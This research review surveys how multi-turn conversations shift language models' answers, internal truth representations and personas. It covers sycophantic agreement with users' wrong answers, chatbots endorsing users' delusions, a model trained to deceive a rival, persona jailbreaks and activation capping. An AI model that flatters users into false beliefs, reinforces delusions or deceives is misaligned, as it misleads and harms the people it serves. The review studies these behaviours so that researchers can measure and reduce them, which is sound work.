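Jeong and colleagues report that persuasion increased research time by 56% and the number of websites by 16.3% compared with a neutral conversation. Compared with no conversation, persuasion increased research time by only 15% and left the number of websites about the same. In coding, too, agents in the persuasive condition worked much like those without a prior conversation, and the neutral conversation changed the averages most. The experiment therefore shows that an earlier conversation can affect later work, but gives little reason to attribute the effect to persuasion.

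Agents that had changed their stance acted almost the same as those that hadn't (3.2 searches against 3.0, and 95 seconds against 98), whereas they should have acted differently if a changed belief were driving the behaviour. The combinations of character and tactic where the most changes persisted did not show reliably larger effects on behaviour either. In a supplementary test on two moral scenarios about jumping the queue at a deli, the agents that kept their view made more searches than those that gave it up (7.2 against 5.3).

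Telling agents directly what they believed had a clearer effect. Agents told that they believed an unrelated claim and should let that belief guide the task made 3.2 searches on average, while agents told to act on their disbelief made 4.4. But because the prompt explicitly told them to let the belief or disbelief affect their behaviour, the difference could come from following instructions rather than from a belief left over from an earlier conversation.

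### How long influence lasts in real conversations

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long influence lasts, using 390,447 messages between chatbots and 19 people who had experienced delusions while using them. Many of these people believed that their chatbot was sentient or that they had made it sentient. A language model labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

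In Mehta and colleagues' statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this influence decays exponentially. They estimated a separate decay rate λ for each direction of influence. After n further messages from the party being influenced, a fraction exp(−λn) of the influence remains, so the half-life is ln 2 / λ messages. The last column of the table gives the average accumulated influence in log-odds, where 1.09 means the odds of a delusional message are about three times as high.

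| Influence | Half-life, in messages | Left after one message | Average accumulated influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User on chatbot | 0.46 | 22% | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.81 | 42% | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 2.40 | 75% | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 2.52 | 76% | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but about 78% of that effect was gone one reply later. The chatbot's effect on the user began much weaker but lasted longer, so it was the larger effect after about two turns. The 78% drop is close to the decay of about 80% per turn that Chen reports after a single assertion, though the two studies measure different things.

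The chatbot's replies can keep a delusion going after the direct effect of the user's message has faded. Three replies later, only about 1% of the user's direct influence is left, but the chatbot's first delusional reply still has about 44% of its influence on the chatbot's own output. Each time the chatbot endorses the delusion again, it adds to that influence. Mehta and colleagues found that once the chatbot's influence on itself was high, it tended to stay high for up to 17 of its messages, while the user's influence on the chatbot stayed high for up to 4. The chatbot may therefore not recover within a few turns, even though its influence on itself has a half-life of two and a half messages.

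These are correlations over time, and Mehta and colleagues didn't manipulate what either party wrote. A conversation that stays on one delusional subject will produce runs of delusional messages from both sides, even if neither side's earlier messages cause the later ones. The users also didn't stop pressing, so the half-lives are estimates of how influence would fade, not observations of a chatbot after the pressure stopped. The sample came largely from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. The labels are also imperfect, as human raters agreed with about two-thirds of the labelling model's decisions to mark a user message as delusional.

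The results fit the experiments in which a model's own earlier replies led it to keep an answer. They also suggest that removing only the user's messages may not undo a shift.

### Deleting the persuasive text

A chat doesn't change the model's weights, so deleting the whole exchange must bring back the original probabilities for each answer. Less drastic repairs need testing. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) exposed models to pressure towards a false claim, then tried various repairs on 14 combinations of model and dataset. A repair counted as successful if the model then performed as well as one that had never been under pressure.

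Attempts to undo the shift mostly failed when the pressure stayed in the context. An ordinary instruction to reset, a higher-priority system instruction and a retraction by the user each succeeded in 2 of the 14 combinations, and asking the model to verify the facts succeeded in 3. The retraction's failure is the most surprising, because the user had explicitly withdrawn the false claim. Removing, shortening, summarising or reconstructing the conversation history worked much more reliably.

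A correction within the conversation can partly reverse the shift in a model's internal activations. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports this for a conversation in which a model had gone along with claims about chakras. The researchers told the model that it was under evaluation and had it criticise its own replies. The reversal may only show that the model had taken on the role of a critic, an explanation the paper also considers.

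Deleting only the user's messages leaves the model's replies in the context, so it tests something different from deleting the whole exchange. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a short note naming the correct answer fixed 80.2% of a model's errors when the context held no earlier reply from the model, but 23.3% when it held the model's own wrong answer and reasoning. After allowing for errors that disappeared without any note, the note's benefit was still about 40 percentage points smaller when the wrong answer and reasoning were present. Adding a valid argument to the note in that condition raised the share of errors corrected from 23.3% to 71.4%.

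The researchers found no clear difference between showing the reasoning as the model's own previous turn and quoting it. But in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, Gemma stopped favouring its first answer once the prompt attributed that answer to another model. This may be because Gemma saw only an answer, while here the context also contained an argument for it, which could influence the model whoever wrote it. When a user talks a model into a false claim, the model will often have written its own defence of that claim, and deleting the user's messages leaves the defence in the context.

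Summaries helped in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, but they carry a similar risk. A summary that records a false claim as an agreed conclusion may preserve the shift even though it removes the pressure that caused it.

Deleting the entire conversation restores the model's original answer, whether or not that answer was right. A larger rerun of Tran's test covered two models, with 269 new persistent errors in one and 298 in the other. Starting a fresh chat corrected at most about 2% of them.

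## What changes inside the model when its answer shifts?

When a conversation shifts a model's answer, the model's activations change, which are the numbers it computes from the context as it writes. Researchers can read these numbers with a probe, or overwrite some of them and see whether the answer changes. In some conversations, the pattern that separates true answers from false ones reverses for the topic under discussion but not for general facts. Overwriting the activations of a few components can undo much of the effect of a user's opinion. It is harder to say whether these changes amount to a changed belief.

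### How a truth probe works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. If true and false statements consistently produce different numbers, a simple formula can tell the statements apart.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind fitted such a formula to Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They worked in four steps:

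- They had a language model write yes-or-no questions with clear answers, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was right. This made "yes" right as often as "no", so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the word.
- They gave Gemma each question twice, once with "Yes" as its own reply and once with "No".
- They recorded the residual stream, h, at that reply.
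- On 90% of the questions, they fitted a logistic regression. It finds weights w and a constant b for which the score φ = w · h + b is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. They used the other 10% to check the probe and choose a layer.

The weights w define a "truth direction" in the model's activations. Because the researchers supply both replies, the probe can also score an answer Gemma would not have given.

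To summarise a whole set of questions, Lampinen and colleagues use a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(question, right answer) − φ(question, wrong answer)]

Suppose the probe scores "No" at +3 and "Yes" at −2 on the question about sound. That question adds 5 to the margin. If "No" later falls to −1 and "Yes" rises to +2, it adds −3. A negative margin means the probe now scores the wrong answers as more "true" than the right ones.

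If a conversation lowers both scores by the same amount, the margin stays the same. This matters because one conversation in the study pushed all answers towards "false". The margin is also a sum whose size depends on the number of questions, so it can't be read as a degree of belief.

### General facts held while the topic reversed

Lampinen and colleagues replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had written the chatbot's replies. In one, taken from earlier research, a chatbot discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The table gives the percentage of questions Gemma answered correctly in each context, including an "opposite day" test that I'll call the inversion test.

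| Questions | Fresh chat | Inversion test | After consciousness chat | After chakras chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not reported | not reported | 0 |

The probe's output shifted along with the model's answers. Its margin stayed roughly the same for general facts throughout both conversations but became negative for questions on each conversation's topic.

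The chakra result is more striking. Half the questions in each set have "no" as the right answer, so a model that began agreeing with everything would score about 50%. To score 0%, Gemma had to consistently answer as someone who accepted the chakra claims would.

The consciousness result is weaker. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 22 questions, with 19 right answers before the conversation and 8 after it. A score of 8 out of 22 isn't clearly different from guessing. The answer key also depends on the assumption that Gemma has no conscious experience, which some philosophers would dispute.

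The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and hardly appeared in the 4-billion-parameter version. Lampinen and colleagues couldn't run the same test on Qwen3 14B, because it answered the consciousness questions at chance level even in a fresh chat. The evidence for reversal during a conversation therefore comes from one family of models and a handful of scripts.

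Adding text doesn't automatically reverse a truth direction. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma) compared truth directions with and without added context in four models. The two directions were roughly unrelated in the early layers but converged in the middle ones.

### What a probe can mistake for truth

In the inversion test, the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples follow, including a reply that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun. Lampinen and colleagues had fitted a probe for truth only in fresh chats, and its scores reversed after this prompt, so that wrong answers scored as true. The scores from a probe for ethical right and wrong also reversed.

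That prompt gives Gemma no reason to change its view of the sun. The probe had apparently learned to detect the answer the model is supposed to give, which in an ordinary chat is the true one.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) produced the same confusion in a game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so if a probe is fitted only on those exchanges, we can't tell which of the two it has learned.

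Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B until it deceived the rival every time. When a probe fitted only on ally cases was applied to rival cases, it ranked a true 1 above a true 0 only 0.6% of the time, an almost perfect reversal. A second probe, fitted on both ally and rival cases with the true bit as the label, ranked them correctly every time from the same activations. The true bit could therefore still be decoded, even though the first probe seemed to show that it was gone. However, the second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have just picked up a copy of the bit from the prompt.

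Lampinen and colleagues addressed this problem by adding opposite-day examples, labelled with the real answers, to the probe's training set. The margins for the two conversations come from this more robust probe and still reversed.

A probe trained on opposite-day examples could still be tracking what the speaker sincerely believes instead of what is true. On opposite day, Gemma is still the usual assistant following a silly rule, so both give the same label to every example in the training set. The labels differ only when the speaker is a believer in chakras. To separate the two, one could train a probe on topic questions from several role-play conversations, labelled with the real answers, and test it on a new conversation. If it worked, the truth would still be recoverable from the activations in mid-conversation. Lampinen and colleagues don't report such a test.

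Two papers give reason to expect a truth direction to depend on the speaker or the surrounding text. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that models learn truthfulness as a trait of a type of source, because accurate sources share beliefs and a style of writing. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) showed that a very small model can learn a truth direction just because true statements tend to appear near other true statements. A direction learned this way could well shift when the context fills with false statements.

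### Role-play or changed belief?

Lampinen and colleagues think Gemma's activations reorganise to fit the role it is playing, while its knowledge does not change. They ran three further comparisons that are relevant to this interpretation.

They first held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's side as close to the script as possible. The truth direction reversed much as it had in the replay. They take this similarity as consistent with role-play, since the reversal doesn't require Gemma to have written the replies. But a model's activations depend on the text in its context, regardless of who wrote it, so a change in belief would produce the same result.

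Next, the researchers replayed an argument between two language models about whether they were conscious, with Gemma alternating between the two roles. After a few exchanges, the probe's margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. This is the best evidence for role-play, because the swings followed the part Gemma was playing, whereas a listener might be swayed by each speaker in turn.

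Finally, they put the unusual claims into stories that a user had asked for. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the probe's reading. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's own name changed it somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did. So the presence of the claims isn't enough to produce the larger shift seen in the conversations. This doesn't count against belief change, because people also learn less about the world from a story than from someone speaking in earnest.

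Results from explicit role-play are a problem for the role-play account. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They tested it on claims that were credible then but are now known to be false, such as the claim that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light. When a prompt described the character, the model identified itself as that person every time, but the truth probe's scores changed little. False claims that the character would have accepted still scored higher than false claims he would have rejected.

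The two studies used different models and read the activations at different places, so their results may not conflict. Taken at face value, they suggest that the truth direction moves least when the pretence is obvious and most when the model appears to speak for itself. This pattern is odd if the shift is role-play. It is also unclear how a role that reverses the truth direction differs from a belief that lasts as long as the conversation.

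A model also has to keep track of what is true in the situation a text describes. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) tests whether probes can recover such facts, such as whether a chest in a short text is empty. Tran cites a related result from *Language Models Encode the Contextual Truth of Propositions* (Sarkar, Ramu and Rudinger, 2026). In a collaborative dialogue between two models, a partner's assertion could shift a model's linear representation of whether a proposition was true. Accepting a partner's word is an ordinary part of working together, so "role-play" isn't an obvious description of this shift.

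### Context as evidence about what to imitate

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer an account that fits parts of both views. Training gives a model many concepts it might follow, such as a neutral assistant or a ruthless schemer, and the context serves as evidence about which one applies. For a concept c, its absence c′ and a context x, the model's belief that c applies is

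p(c | x) = σ( log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)] ),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns log-odds into a probability. The first term is the model's leaning before the conversation. The second measures how much better c explains the conversation than c′ does.

Suppose that the log-odds of c start at −6 and each turn adds one unit of evidence.

| Turn | Log-odds | Probability of c |
| --- | --- | --- |
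| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 2 | −4 | 2% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% |
| 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 8 | +2 | 88% |
| 10 | +4 | 98% |

The evidence arrives at a constant rate, but the probability rises by only 12 points over the first four turns and by 76 over the next four. Someone who saw only the answers might think something dramatic had happened at turn 6.

In practice, each further example counts for less than the one before. Bigelow and colleagues therefore write the log-odds after N examples as

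log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α),

where b is the starting leaning, γ sets the strength of the evidence and α sets how fast it tails off. The illustration has b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0. With α = 0.5, the midpoint would come at example 36 instead of turn 6, and the rise from 12% to 88% would stretch from example 16 to example 64.

The remaining term, a·m, stands for activation steering, in which researchers add a chosen direction to the model's activations with strength m. In this account, steering changes the model's starting leaning. In the illustration, steering that adds 2 to the log-odds moves the midpoint from turn 6 to turn 4.

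Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on Llama-3.1-8B. They filled the context with up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered as a persona such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist would, then asked the model whether a new statement was something it would say. They fitted the equation to average behaviour and used it to predict the results at steering strengths left out of the fit. The predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

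The S-shaped curve describes the averages very well, but any steadily growing sum passed through a sigmoid would produce the same shape, so the fit doesn't show that the model performs Bayesian inference. The contexts also contained consistent examples of a persona, with no user pressing a claim. In Huang, Kwak and An's persuasion test, most flips came in the first two turns, which would fit the equation only if the models had weakly favoured their own answers at the start.

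The "belief" in this equation is about which concept the model should follow. A model could become nearly certain that it is writing the lines of a chakra enthusiast without any change in what it would say about chakras elsewhere. This would explain why the model still gets general facts right, since an enthusiast still knows that sound needs air. However, the equation treats all evidence as equal. In the argument between two models, a change of speaker was enough to reverse the probe's reading, so some messages evidently carry far more weight than others.

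### How a user's opinion reaches the answer

A probe can't show what causes an answer. Lampinen and colleagues read Gemma's activations after the answer was in place, so they couldn't test whether the truth direction produced it. In a separate experiment, they steered activations just before the answer. The direction that pushed Gemma towards "yes" in a fresh chat still did so after the conversation on consciousness, but it pushed Gemma towards "no" after the one on chakras.

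Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, traced the causal path more closely. They used multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly until the user wrote something like "I believe the answer is (B)". They ran the model with and without the user's opinion, then copied activations from the run without it into the run with it. If this restores the correct answer, the replaced activations must have carried the opinion's effect.

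They score the recovery as

(D_patched − D_opinion) / (D_plain − D_opinion),

where D is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for the user's answer. If D is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it and 1 after the replacement, the recovery is 3/6, or one half.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the stated opinion starts to reach the last token of the prompt at about layer 12 of 32, but the model starts to select an answer only at layer 17. Chen and colleagues identified layer 17 using a control that swapped the letters of two options, which changed the correct letter without anyone stating an opinion. In that control, replacing activations before layer 17 had almost no effect.

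Attention heads, the components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones, carry the user's answer into the model's output. A few early "opinion heads" bring in the user's choice, and later "answer retrieval heads" then fetch it instead of the right answer.

Intervening on the opinion heads changes many answers. Replacing the output of the top four heads in Llama cut agreement with the user's wrong answer from 100% to 13.5%. The starting figure was 100% because Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which the user's opinion had swayed the model. Switching off a single head raised accuracy by up to 44 points when the prompt included the user's opinion, and lowered it by at most 6 points when it didn't. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the effect was spread over more heads.

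Eight of the ten strongest opinion heads were the same when the user described the answer without naming it, for example as the lightest and most abundant element. Eight of ten were also the same in the paper's "multi-round" setting, where the model answered first and the user then proposed a different answer. The user objected only once, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same heads would act if a user repeated an opinion for ten turns. Chen and colleagues leave extended dialogue as an open question.

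When the user asked "Are you sure?" without naming an answer, only four of the ten heads matched. Several of the others carried the model's original correct answer, apparently to suppress it. The difference Tran found between bare disagreement and a named answer therefore seems to exist inside the model too, at least in Llama. Gemma changed its answer under bare disagreement on too few questions for the same analysis.

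Chen and colleagues also examined the base version of Llama, which has had no training on human approval. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in both versions, but the trained version's ten strongest heads had less than half as much effect in the base model. Later training seems to strengthen a tendency the model already had.

### Does the right answer survive inside the model?

If a model only complies with a user, one might expect its activations to still contain the right answer. The heads that respond to "Are you sure?" seem to carry that answer, but they may only be copying it from the model's first reply, much as Jayabahu's probe may have read the bit from the prompt.

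When the user names a wrong answer, the retrieval heads carry that answer. Chen and colleagues found no sign that the model first retrieves the right answer and then overrides it. The opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's choice but little of its content. When Chen and colleagues moved the opinion heads' output to an unrelated question, it raised the probability of the original wrong answer only about a fifth as much as the retrieval heads' output did. This looks more like deference than a reassessment of the evidence, though people who defer to an expert may also come to believe what the expert says.

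A model may not be using a correct answer that a probe can read inside it. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested a base version of the model OLMo 2 on negated statements, without any user pressure. A probe separated true statements from false ones perfectly, but the model's own answers barely did, with a sensitivity of 0.80 on a scale where 0 means no discrimination. Training on example answers raised this to 3.36. The base model already had the information but used it poorly. A gap between a probe's result and a model's answer therefore doesn't prove that the model is withholding an answer.

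The opposite inference is no safer, because the probe's reading in Tran's study rose with whichever answer Qwen2.5-7B kept, right or wrong. Gemma's probe reading also changed at least once without a matching change in its answers. After the self-critical turn that partly reversed the chakra shift, the probe's margin for general facts fell, but Gemma still got 94.8% of them right.

Sturgeon and colleagues combined the probe with two tests of behaviour. In the first, they presented a false claim as the model's own statement and then challenged it. In the second, they checked whether the model reasoned from the claim when answering a later question. They scaled the probe's output so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. The results below are for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of training that do change the weights.

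| Training | Rise in probe score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-character examples | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Fuller character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The fuller character training moved the probe score less than half as far as the narrow training did, but the model defended its claims slightly more often. The claims differed between the two, so the results aren't strictly comparable. The probe score alone would have been a poor guide to how firmly the model stood by what it said.

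Researchers could use the same combination in a long conversation, overwriting the opinion heads partway through and then checking the model's related answers and actions as well as its direct answer. If only the direct answer returned to the original, the user's claim must have affected the rest of the model's behaviour through something other than those heads.

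## Does a persona hold over a long conversation?

Explaining a shifted answer as role-play assumes that the model has a usual character to depart from. Long conversations weaken that assumption. When an instruction assigns the model a character, that character tends to fade, and the model sounds more and more like its default assistant. Some conversations also move the model away from that default. Neither persona is reliably stable, so "persona drift" can mean that a model is becoming more like an assistant or less like one.

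### Assigned and default personas

An assigned persona comes from text in the context, usually a system message, which is an instruction the developer places before the conversation. When no persona is assigned, the model replies as its default persona, the helpful assistant. It acquires this default in post-training, the stages after next-token training in which developers shape its behavior with example conversations and human ratings.

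An assigned persona is stable if the model keeps matching the persona's description as the conversation grows. *SPASM* (2026) tests this with a fixed set of questions about the character. The model answers them before the conversation starts and again before each turn, in a copy of the conversation. If the meaning of the answers changes, the persona has drifted.

Because the default persona has no short description to check against, researchers compare the model's behaviour in a long conversation with its behaviour in a fresh chat, or compare its activations with those it normally has when acting as an assistant. A stable default persona would stay close to these baselines whatever the user talks about.

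### A hundred turns in character

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test of assigned personas. It covered seven models: two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of 102 turns. In some conversations the user interviewed the character ("What is your favorite book or author?"), and in the rest the user made ordinary requests taken from real chats ("Could I have a recipe for shortbread?").

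The persona instruction stayed in the system message throughout. Each model's longest conversation ran to between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, and every model could handle at least 131,000, so any fading of a character was not caused by its description being cut off.

The researchers cut each conversation at ten points, from no history to all 102 turns, and asked the same test questions at each point. They did the same with models that had no persona. A judge model also scored the replies within the conversations for style, knowledge of the character and staying in role.

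| Measure | Change as the conversation grew | Task conversations compared with interviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replies in character | Fell | Fell from turn 7, against only the last turns in interviews |
| Personality scores: distance from the character | Rose | Mostly no clear difference |
| Personality scores: distance from the model without a persona | Fell | Fell further |
| Quality of answers about the character | Fell | No clear difference |
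| Refusals of harmful requests | Rose | Rose less |

From turn 14 onwards, replies were significantly less in character in task conversations than in interviews. But on some measures, the table doesn't show the persona fading faster in task conversations. When the test question was about the character's own life or expertise, the kind of conversation that came before it made little difference.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also searched for word patterns that distinguish a character's answers from the default assistant's. For example, "magnificent" was typical of Gaston, the hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, and "As an AI" was typical of the default. After the full conversation, they found 41% fewer distinguishing patterns (95% confidence interval 36.5 to 45.7%). The characters' original patterns had become rarer and the default's more common.

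The models mostly went back to their default behaviour rather than getting worse in general. For example, characters at first answered more harmful requests than the default assistant did, but this difference shrank. Two results don't fit this pattern. In interviews, characters refused more harmless questions than the default from the start, and they refused even more as the conversation went on. In long task conversations, the gap on a test of following precise instructions closed because the models without a persona got worse, so the default wasn't fixed here either.

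Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation history dilutes the persona description. Length can't be the whole explanation, because interviews and tasks still differed when the researchers compared conversations with equal numbers of tokens. Interview questions repeatedly refer to the persona, for example by asking about its childhood or favourite book, while some task messages, such as "Who made you?" and "What data can you access?", are questions people would normally put to an AI. The model's own replies probably matter too, because each one in the default voice stays in the context as an example for the next.

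Larger models lost less of the character. The researchers sorted the models into three size groups and estimated that each step up in size reduced the loss on questions about the character by about 18 points. The largest group contained only Gemini, so part of this effect could come from other differences between Gemini and the open models.

The judge scored in-character replies reliably, coming within one point of a human rater on a five-point scale 94% of the time. It was unreliable on general instructions, where answers appeared to improve as the characters faded, and agreed with the human only slightly more often than chance.

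### Newer models fade too

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6. Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day, and four judge models rated the symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54. Over 14 replies, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

Repeating the full description at intervals slowed the later decline by 35 to 38%. Instructions that named the particular behaviours that had faded slowed it by 87%, but neither method stopped it.

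Some of the decline may have causes other than drift. The judges saw only the last four messages at each check, and a student who has moved on to a new subject may have fewer chances to show a symptom. Still, the specific instructions kept the scores much higher, so the models could continue playing the part.

Leins and colleagues also point to earlier work in which models stayed in character when asked about themselves directly, but their spontaneous behaviour drifted. A test like the one in *SPASM* could therefore miss part of the fading. Tests of beliefs have the same problem, because a model's direct answer can be inconsistent with its actions.

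### Finding the default persona in the activations

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default persona inside Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The method has four steps:

- They instructed each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per role to questions that different characters would answer differently.
- They kept the answers in which a judge model found that the role came through, and averaged the activations over each answer's tokens. This gave an average activation for each role.
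- They did the same for answers the model gave as its ordinary self.
- They subtracted the average across the fully played roles from the average for the ordinary self.

The result is a direction v, the "Assistant Axis". If h is the activation during a reply, the reply's position on the axis is the projection h · v. A high value means the model is close to its default assistant persona.

Lu and colleagues found the same direction again when they looked for the main way the roles' activations differ. The roles lay along a line with bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. The default assistant was almost at the very end of the line, on the side of the evaluators and consultants. The roles were arranged along the line in nearly the same way in all three models.

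Steering the models along v confirmed that the direction affects behaviour. When told to be a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. When steered away from the assistant end, it said it was Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar scale and uses it to measure how far individual internal features push a model from assistant to role-play.

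The axis measures little besides distance from the default. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. A low value also doesn't show that the model's beliefs have changed. Sturgeon, Africa and Black found that the truth probe's readings for Llama hardly changed when the model played Darwin.

### Which conversations move the default

Lu and colleagues then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with no persona assigned. The three models stayed in the assistant's range when the user wanted help with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. A low value was most likely after messages that disclosed emotional distress, pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, or asked for writing in a particular voice.

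The content of the latest user message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message and less on its previous position.

That may be right, but the figures don't prove it. A message about childhood grief also identifies the conversation as therapy, and therapy conversations have low values on average, so the prediction would work fairly well even if the drift built up slowly within each conversation. Putting the same final message after different histories would distinguish the two explanations.

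One of their case studies does support the conclusion. A user told Qwen to be a broker of inside information, and its position on the axis dropped. When the user then asked for ordinary explanations, Qwen's position rose back into the assistant's range, and it later refused a request about fake passports in half of the runs. The assigned persona had faded after a few normal requests, even though the instruction to be a broker was still in the context. The characters in task conversations faded in much the same way.

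### How far stabilising helps

To keep a model near its default, Lu and colleagues set a minimum τ for the position on the axis and corrected the activations whenever they fell below it:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If v has length 1 and τ is 5, the formula adds 3v to a reply at position 2, raising it to 5, and leaves a reply at position 7 unchanged. The researchers call this activation capping. They applied it at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with τ close to the assistant's typical position.

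With capping, jailbreaks that assign a persona produced nearly 60% fewer harmful answers, and the models did no worse on four tests of general ability. Jailbreaks are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, and without capping these succeeded 65 to 89% of the time across the three models. A 60% reduction would still leave a success rate of roughly 26 to 35%, compared with at most 4.5% when the user asked the same questions without a jailbreak. Lu and colleagues chose the best of many settings by their results on these tests, so new jailbreaks might well succeed more often.

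The most relevant evidence on belief shifts is a single conversation in which a simulated user became convinced that they were discovering a new kind of mind in Qwen. Qwen hedged at first, then drifted along the axis and told the user they were "touching the edges of something real". When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, Qwen kept hedging. So keeping the persona stable may also keep some stated beliefs stable, at least beliefs about the model itself. Nobody has tested this on the factual and moral questions that the pressure experiments use.

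Capping requires access to the model's activations, which users of closed models don't have. The four ability tests also don't include role-play, and keeping a model near its default could easily make it worse at playing a character the user has asked for.

### Long coding sessions

The three models in Lu and colleagues' coding conversations barely drifted, but real sessions with a coding agent last far longer than 15 turns. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models a 1,242-turn session with Anthropic's Claude Code, cut off at up to 12 points. After each cut, they asked questions such as "What's your favorite programming language?" and compared the answers with those given after meaningless filler of the same length. A model might say it has no preferences after the filler but answer "Python" after the coding session.

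A judge model scored how closely each answer kept to the usual assistant manner, from 0 to 3. The session lowered the score by at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23 models. In a larger set of 57 sessions, the shift was present at the first of ten checkpoints and then declined slightly, so it didn't grow as the conversation got longer. Compaction, in which the software condenses the older part of the context to save space, made almost no difference. Newer models vary widely. In a September 2026 extension, the shift was 1.20 points in Claude Opus 5 and close to zero in GPT-6.

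This is weaker evidence that the default moves than it first appears. Claude wrote the assistant's side of the main session, so the other models may have picked up Claude's voice. In the larger set, judges from five model families disagreed even on the direction of the average shift. The models also answered questions about what they are in nearly the same way with or without the session. Ding and colleagues therefore claim only that the models' manner changed, not any underlying persona, which is consistent with Lu and colleagues' result that coding keeps the activations near the default.

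A reminder of about 78 tokens brought the scores back almost to the maximum. But the reminder includes a statement that the model has no aesthetic preferences, and several of the questions that follow it are about the model's preferences. The high scores may mostly show that the models followed a recent instruction.

### When models talk to each other

Another way to study the default is to have models talk to each other without a human user. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with a different model. They used an embedding model to compare the replies in meaning and style, after subtracting the average for each topic.

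When copies of the same model debated each other, their conversations began in a region shared with other models and ended in one specific to that model. This also happened when the copies weren't assigned sides, and selected debates ended in similar places when repeated. Ko and Geiping call these end regions attractors. They cite an extreme case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, where over 90% of conversations between two copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols.

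One of the measurements behind the claim is weaker evidence than the repeated debates. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's endpoints, and Ko and Geiping take any value above 1 as a sign that the models are separate. But the average squared distance includes both models' spreads, so the value is always above 1. Two models with identical sets of endpoints would score about 2, and four of the eight models score less than that.

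When two different models debated, their endpoints were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. On a scale of movement towards the partner, where 0 is where a model would have ended with its own copy and 1 is its partner's region, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67. Chance inflates these figures somewhat, because a model's endpoint with its own copy is both the starting point for measuring movement and part of what defines the direction towards the partner.

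Models that came to write alike didn't always come to agree. After each turn, the models rated their own stance on the topic from 1 to 5. GPT, Gemini and Qwen models drifted towards neutral whichever side they were assigned, as GPT-4o did when it argued with people in Jiang and colleagues' study. Grok 4.1 stayed strongly in favour, even when its replies came to resemble its partner's.

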